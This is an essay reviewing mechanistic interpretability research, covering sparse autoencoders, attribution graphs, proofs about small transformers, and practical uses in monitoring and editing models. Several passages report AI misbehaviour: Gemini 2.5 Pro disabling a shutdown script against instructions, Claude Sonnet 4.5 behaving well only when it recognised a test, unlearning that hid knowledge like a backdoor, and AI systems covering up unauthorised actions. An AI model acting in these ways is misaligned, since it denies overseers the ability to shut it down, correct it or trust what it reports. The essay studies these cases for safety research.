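The same seems true of neural networks. Millière and Buckner (2024) say in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that writing out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function would be possible, but useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about explaining how networks learn, and describe the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity.

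*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding partly by successful prediction, even on arbitrary inputs, but requires the prediction to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms. Someone who has the weights can predict every output perfectly without that knowledge, by running a copy of the network and reading off the answer.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

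When researchers replace a network's original activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the network's predictions get worse, so the autoencoder's latents don't capture everything that matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this replacement raised the loss in nine models, by amounts ranging from 0.08 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose from 2.73 to 2.81, which means the probability the model assigned to the correct next token typically fell by about 9%.

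Late in training, reducing the loss by even a small amount takes a great deal of computing power, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) expressed the damage as lost training. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with the 10% figure for GPT-4 from this paper.

Some of the damage arises because researchers usually train autoencoders only to reproduce activations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) added a short final training stage that also rewarded preserving the model's predictions, which removed 20–50% of the extra loss. Several other corrections worked about equally well, and combining them added little, so they were probably all fixing the same error. Results on other tests of the latents were mixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* let the direction in which activations vary most bypass the autoencoder, which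 reduced the damage by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 3% for Llama.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines how much of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error a linear map can predict from the original activations. Suppose the activations are 3 times a direction A plus 2 times a perpendicular direction B, and the autoencoder has a latent only for A. The error is then 2 times B, which a linear map can recover exactly by measuring how far the activations point along B. Predictable error may therefore consist of ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

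In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map could typically predict about half of the autoencoder's error, though the figure varied between 15% and 72%. The predictable part shrank as the autoencoders grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across autoencoders of very different sizes, with the number of active latents fixed. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If this trend continues, adding latents will never remove all of the error.

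The unpredictable part also seems to differ qualitatively from the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left more of its input unexplained (59% compared with 54%), and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. But both parts contributed to the extra loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't just noise that the model ignores.

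The leftover doesn't show that the network contains something other than features, because it depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. Engels and colleagues could predict half of the otherwise unpredictable part from the autoencoder's own output. Some of it may be a by-product of how autoencoders estimate the strengths of latents, but a more powerful estimation method hardly reduced it, so this is unlikely to explain all of it. Whatever the cause, the latents fail the test of conditional irrelevance, because what they omit still affects the network's output.

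### What attribution graphs miss

Attribution graphs use error nodes to represent what their description leaves out. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so it matters how much of the model's answer depends on them.

Researchers use two scores to measure this. The completeness score measures the share of the influence on each node in the graph that comes from features rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures the share of the influence along whole paths, from the words of the prompt to the answer, that never passes through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts, using a new kind of transcoder that beat the alternatives tested. Earlier that year, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reported completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

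The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at every step came from features, 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence along five-step paths would avoid error nodes. So features can account for nearly all the direct influence on each node while much of the influence along paths to the answer remains unexplained.

Even the replacement score may be too lenient. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats it as a measure of how well a transcoder reconstructs the original layers, and argues for the harder test of running the substitute model on its own and comparing its predictions with the original's. This seems the right test for the claim that the features explain the behaviour by themselves.

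Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It can also be hard to tell why a feature is missing from a graph. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, the researchers found that features for the rhyming word became active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line that would end with it. In the others, either the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for it.

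A very incomplete graph can still be right about the main steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. If we want to know why Haiku said Austin and not Sacramento, this is a good explanation, although it leaves out most of what the model was doing. (It even leaves out part of the route to Austin, since the graph also showed a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas.)

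### One small network, explained three times

In modular addition on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers have explained in several stages how small transformers do this, each stage examining something that an earlier account had taken as given. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes this history and adds the latest stage.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a transformer with a single layer in terms of waves, a method that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Fourier. The network uses the Clock algorithm. Like Llama, it represents a number a as a position on several circles, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka) for each of a handful of frequencies k. It then gives each possible answer c a score that is the sum, over those frequencies, of

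cos(k(a + b − c)).

Each term is largest when c is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock, the lowest frequency moves 30° per hour. For 9 + 5, it gives the correct answer, 2, a score of cos 360° = 1, but the answer 3 scores almost as high, at cos 330° ≈ 0.87. With a second frequency that moves 150° per hour, the answer 2 gets a total score of 2, the answer 3 gets 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

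The algorithm multiplies the waves for a and b to get the waves for a + b. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but they treated the step in between as basic and did not describe how the neurons carry it out.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues examined a family of similar networks that differ in how much their attention patterns can vary. Some learned a different algorithm, which averages the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. The neurons then double this angle to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

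The two algorithms make different predictions about the network's scores. The midpoint of two positions that are far apart lies close to the centre of the circle, so its direction is harder to read. In the pizza algorithm, each term of the score is therefore multiplied by

|cos(k(a − b)/2)|,

which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 5 this is 0.5. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is 0, and the midpoint says nothing about the sum. The Clock algorithm has no such weakness. So the account that was right about one network was wrong about its close relatives, even though they do the same task, rather like the algorithms of owls and gerbils.

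Zhong and colleagues had also not explained how the neurons double the angle. They had only confirmed that the neurons do so, by checking the layer's output for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Checking every pair was possible because the network adds only numbers from 0 to 58.

Yip and colleagues examined this last step and found that each of the 512 neurons in their main network responds mostly to one frequency. Within that frequency, the neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its output weights point at twice that angle. Six imaginary neurons, facing 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, show why this works. For a midpoint at 210°, only the neurons facing 180° and 240° are active, and both are equally active. Their outputs point to 360° (the same as 0°) and 480° (the same as 120°). Added together, these outputs point to 60°, which is the same as 420°, twice the midpoint's angle.

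With only six neurons, the result is slightly wrong for many other midpoints. A midpoint at 15° gives about 39° where it should give 30°. With more neurons, facing in many evenly spread directions, the error shrinks. Yip and colleagues recognised this as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an exact integral,

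∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle of directions φ. The right-hand side is the score that the earlier accounts had described. Yip and colleagues used this to prove limits on the layer's error without trying every input, and they found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

By itself, the integral explains how the neurons double an angle, but it doesn't change the pizza algorithm for anyone who had already assumed that they do. The same study also changed the higher-level account. The scores of supposed pizza networks were closer to those of the Clock algorithm than the pizza formula predicts. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker, secondary frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, which compensate when two inputs are nearly opposite. For example, 9 and 3 are opposite on the 12-hour clock at the lowest frequency, but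 at twice that frequency both are at 180°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be.

The scores in this last case didn't fit the formula, which is a good reason to look at a lower level. Researchers had no such warning before *The Clock and the Pizza*. Even a perfectly accurate account of one network doesn't show whether a similar network works differently, so researchers who want to apply it to other networks have to look inside those too. None of these discoveries is needed to predict which answer such a network will give, because "it adds and wraps around" is enough for that. They matter if we want to know which sums bring the network closest to a mistake.

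## Which practical purposes need the lowest level?

If the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of an explanation, then how far down researchers have to go depends on what they want to do with a network. Many want to make AI systems safer, which can mean guaranteeing how a model behaves, monitoring it in use, editing it, or finding problems nobody thought to look for. These tasks need very different amounts of detail.

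### Guaranteeing behaviour

Testing shows how a model behaves only on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, each with one attention head and no layers of neurons. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

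In the models, the attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies what it attends to into the output. Given 20, 17, 5 and 19, it puts about 76% of its attention on 20, 22% on 19 and 2% on 17, so the model outputs 20.

A proof about one of these models consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and an argument that this number can never be higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. The most obvious program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy and can be written without understanding the model, but each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

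Knowing how the model works makes shorter proofs possible. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 17 and 5 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. So to show that the model gets 20, 17, 5, 19 right, the program only needs to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 17, 17, 19 and 20, 5, 5, 19. It then has to go through combinations of only three different numbers. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, so combinations of two are enough.

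| What the program checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about whatever they don't check. An example with invented numbers shows how understanding the model can lead to a stronger guarantee. Suppose the model answers correctly as long as the sum of two terms is positive, and both terms depend on the largest number in the input. If that number is 20, the first term is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. If it is 30, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. A proof that uses this shared dependence can add the terms in each case and guarantee a sum of at least 9. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each term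 separately gets 0 and −1, which never occur together, and can guarantee only −1.

Somebody who knows that the second term depends mostly on the largest number can move its average into the first term, which then equals 10 in both cases. The rest of the second term lies between −1 and 1, so the program can guarantee at least 9. Without this trick, the shortest proof in the table would guarantee only 35% and take about as much computation.

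More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that a single direction, which represents the size of a number, accounts for all of a model's attention. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fit this assumption more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend compact proofs for grading explanations, since the tightness of the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity.

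The main obstacle is noise that nobody can explain. A model's attention depends on the product of several matrices, in which the direction for size is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the other directions would do little harm. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately to save time, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Similarly, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign.

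Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers. They suggest researchers might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

Of the four purposes, this one makes the strongest case for the lowest level, because the theorem is about particular weights and the program has to read them. The full proofs even have to allow for rounding. But someone who had only the weights could do no better than try every input. The higher-level account makes a shorter proof possible, and the weights show how far that account can be trusted. A proof can cover only what people can define formally, such as "the largest number", and nobody has a comparable definition of honesty.

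### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor has to detect, for instance, that a user wants help with a crime, but it doesn't have to explain how the network represents this. A standard tool is the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and raises an alarm if the result is above a cutoff. Researchers train the probe's weights on labelled examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They predicted that a classifier using only a few latents would be interpretable and therefore more robust, so it would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they report that this prediction was mostly false. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, add that autoencoders did worse than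 a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving autoencoders lower priority.

One likely reason is that a classifier built on latents can use only the information that the autoencoder preserves, while a probe can use all of a layer's activations. But a probe needs labelled examples, which aren't always available. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors from descriptions of what the neurons do, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did.

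Monitoring sometimes doesn't require looking inside the model. In one of the DeepMind team's experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that requesting the next one would trigger its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

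This worked because the model wrote down its reasoning, and newer models do less of their thinking in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors will therefore have to rely more on activations.

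Monitors may not need a complete decomposition. The Jacobian lens, a recent Anthropic tool, uses one linear map for each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. This version doesn't show how the weights produce those steps, but a monitor doesn't need that information.

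### Editing a model

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without understanding much about how it works. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction for "this is a test" by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from its activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

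Nanda and colleagues point out that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, and that directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple direction. However, the change was temporary and made for a test, and nobody had to show that the model had lost its ability to recognise tests.

It is harder to verify that something has been removed for good. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The training had lowered the models' scores on questions about the subject, but most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some appeared to work like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour in response to a particular kind of input. Examining neurons helped to show how this happened.

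So two models can fail the same test equally badly even though someone could recover the knowledge from only one of them. Anyone who wants to release a model's weights to the public needs to know which kind of model it is. Its behaviour on the test doesn't show this, so they have to examine the model at a lower level. They may not need to go down to individual weights, though precise edits could require that, as when Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the part of a model that predicts emoticons.

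### Finding problems nobody thought to look for

Researchers can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. A long list of latents is more useful here because they can look through it for surprises. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders a powerful tool for this kind of search, though they recommend building a dataset once researchers have something definite to study.

Their best example comes from a project on why language models make things up. The researchers happened to find latents that seemed to activate depending on whether the model had learned any facts about a person or thing. By changing the strength of these latents, they could make the model output a made-up answer where it would have output "I don't know", or output "I don't know" in reply to a simple question.

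Neither the list nor its units had to be canonical for this to work. In the example of coloured shapes, a single latent for blue squares could show someone that a network responds to blue squares, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Neurons can also be used this way. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the models.

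An incomplete list can reveal a problem but can't rule out others. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from when GPT-4 was among the best models, discusses how complete an explanation would have to be to rule them out. One participant used a scale on which 0% is a model that knows only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and 100% is GPT-4. On this scale, an explanation that scored below about 98% would describe a model no better than the older GPT-3.5, so it might leave out the abilities that made GPT-4 more dangerous.

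Another participant replied that the important differences between the two models were probably in a few crucial places, so explaining those might be enough, but accepted that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would take something like 99.9%. The figures are rough guesses, but the two tasks do differ this much. Searching for problems can be worthwhile with almost any informative units, whereas claiming that no problems remain is close to giving a guarantee.

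### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with a network's high-level properties, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

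They base their case partly on how the alternative has performed. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

They also argue that a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, because the model's weights take up terabytes. If one could, a far simpler model should have been enough. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but an explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter. For example, "it adds" is a good account of how Llama behaves on sums, even though Llama can do many other things.

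Their best point is that compression tends to lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But that is at least as much of a problem for their own approach, since a single direction for honesty is a very compressed description of how a network produces its output. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because quantities such as temperature and pressure capture almost everything about them that affects the weather. Someone would have to show that a direction for honesty does the same for a network.

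Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. They take this to mean that the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves. It could also mean that other components do the same job as the removed layers, as in the machine that scores 100 if either of its two interchangeable parts works.

Representation engineering and sparse autoencoders are more alike than the dispute suggests, because both look for directions in a layer's activations. Representation engineers start with a concept and look for its direction, while researchers using a sparse autoencoder get a list of directions and then have to work out what each one means.

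### The ambitious programme

Other researchers still aim for a full account of the mechanism. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that understanding the mechanism is especially valuable when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming against its developers. Gao compares this to using a debugger to look inside a running program instead of guessing from what it prints.

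In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues tried to make networks easier to understand by forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the matching quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

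This shows that a network can do useful work with units that people can trace one by one. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the unusual training may have created the traceable units. These models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that methods for building interpretable models will become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

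### What the changes of priority show

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by a proxy task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They try the simplest methods first and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

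They give several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested, but existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps. Autoencoders still left considerable errors, which showed no sign of going away. The team had also spent months reducing these errors without knowing how small they had to be for any particular use. Even so, they describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and can't rule out that it would work with more time. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic a few months earlier. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

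Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has given more weight to research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think "at different levels of abstraction".

Besides the decline of written reasoning, Lindsey mentions the need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect future models.

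Most of these reasons have nothing to do with whether networks have base units. Investigating an incident this month would be just as urgent if every network had base units that took ten years to find. The difficulty of finding a decomposition isn't evidence that none exists. Working at several levels of abstraction fits the pluralist view well, but someone who believes in base units could do the same for convenience.

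The disappointing results, by contrast, are some evidence against those latents as base units. If a network represented harmful intent with these latents, a classifier that used a few of them should work well on new kinds of text, and mostly it didn't. Autoencoders' reconstruction error is also some evidence against the latents. But this evidence concerns only one method, and doesn't count against neurons, parts of the weights or whole planes of activations.

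The evidence about neurons has become more favourable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay argued that the prospects for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Shone and Dunlap posted their results, from an Anthropic programme, ten days before Lindsey's update. So these teams' priorities are a poor guide to what networks consist of.

The change may also affect how much evidence there is in future. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers always compare their methods with easier alternatives that ignore a model's internals, work will survive because it wins those comparisons, not because it produces understanding. In a comment on the DeepMind team's announcement, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

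Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer, because they accept a successful prediction about a model as a proxy task. Researchers could therefore use this standard to test claims about base units, choosing interventions for which neurons, latents and parts of the weights lead to different predictions.
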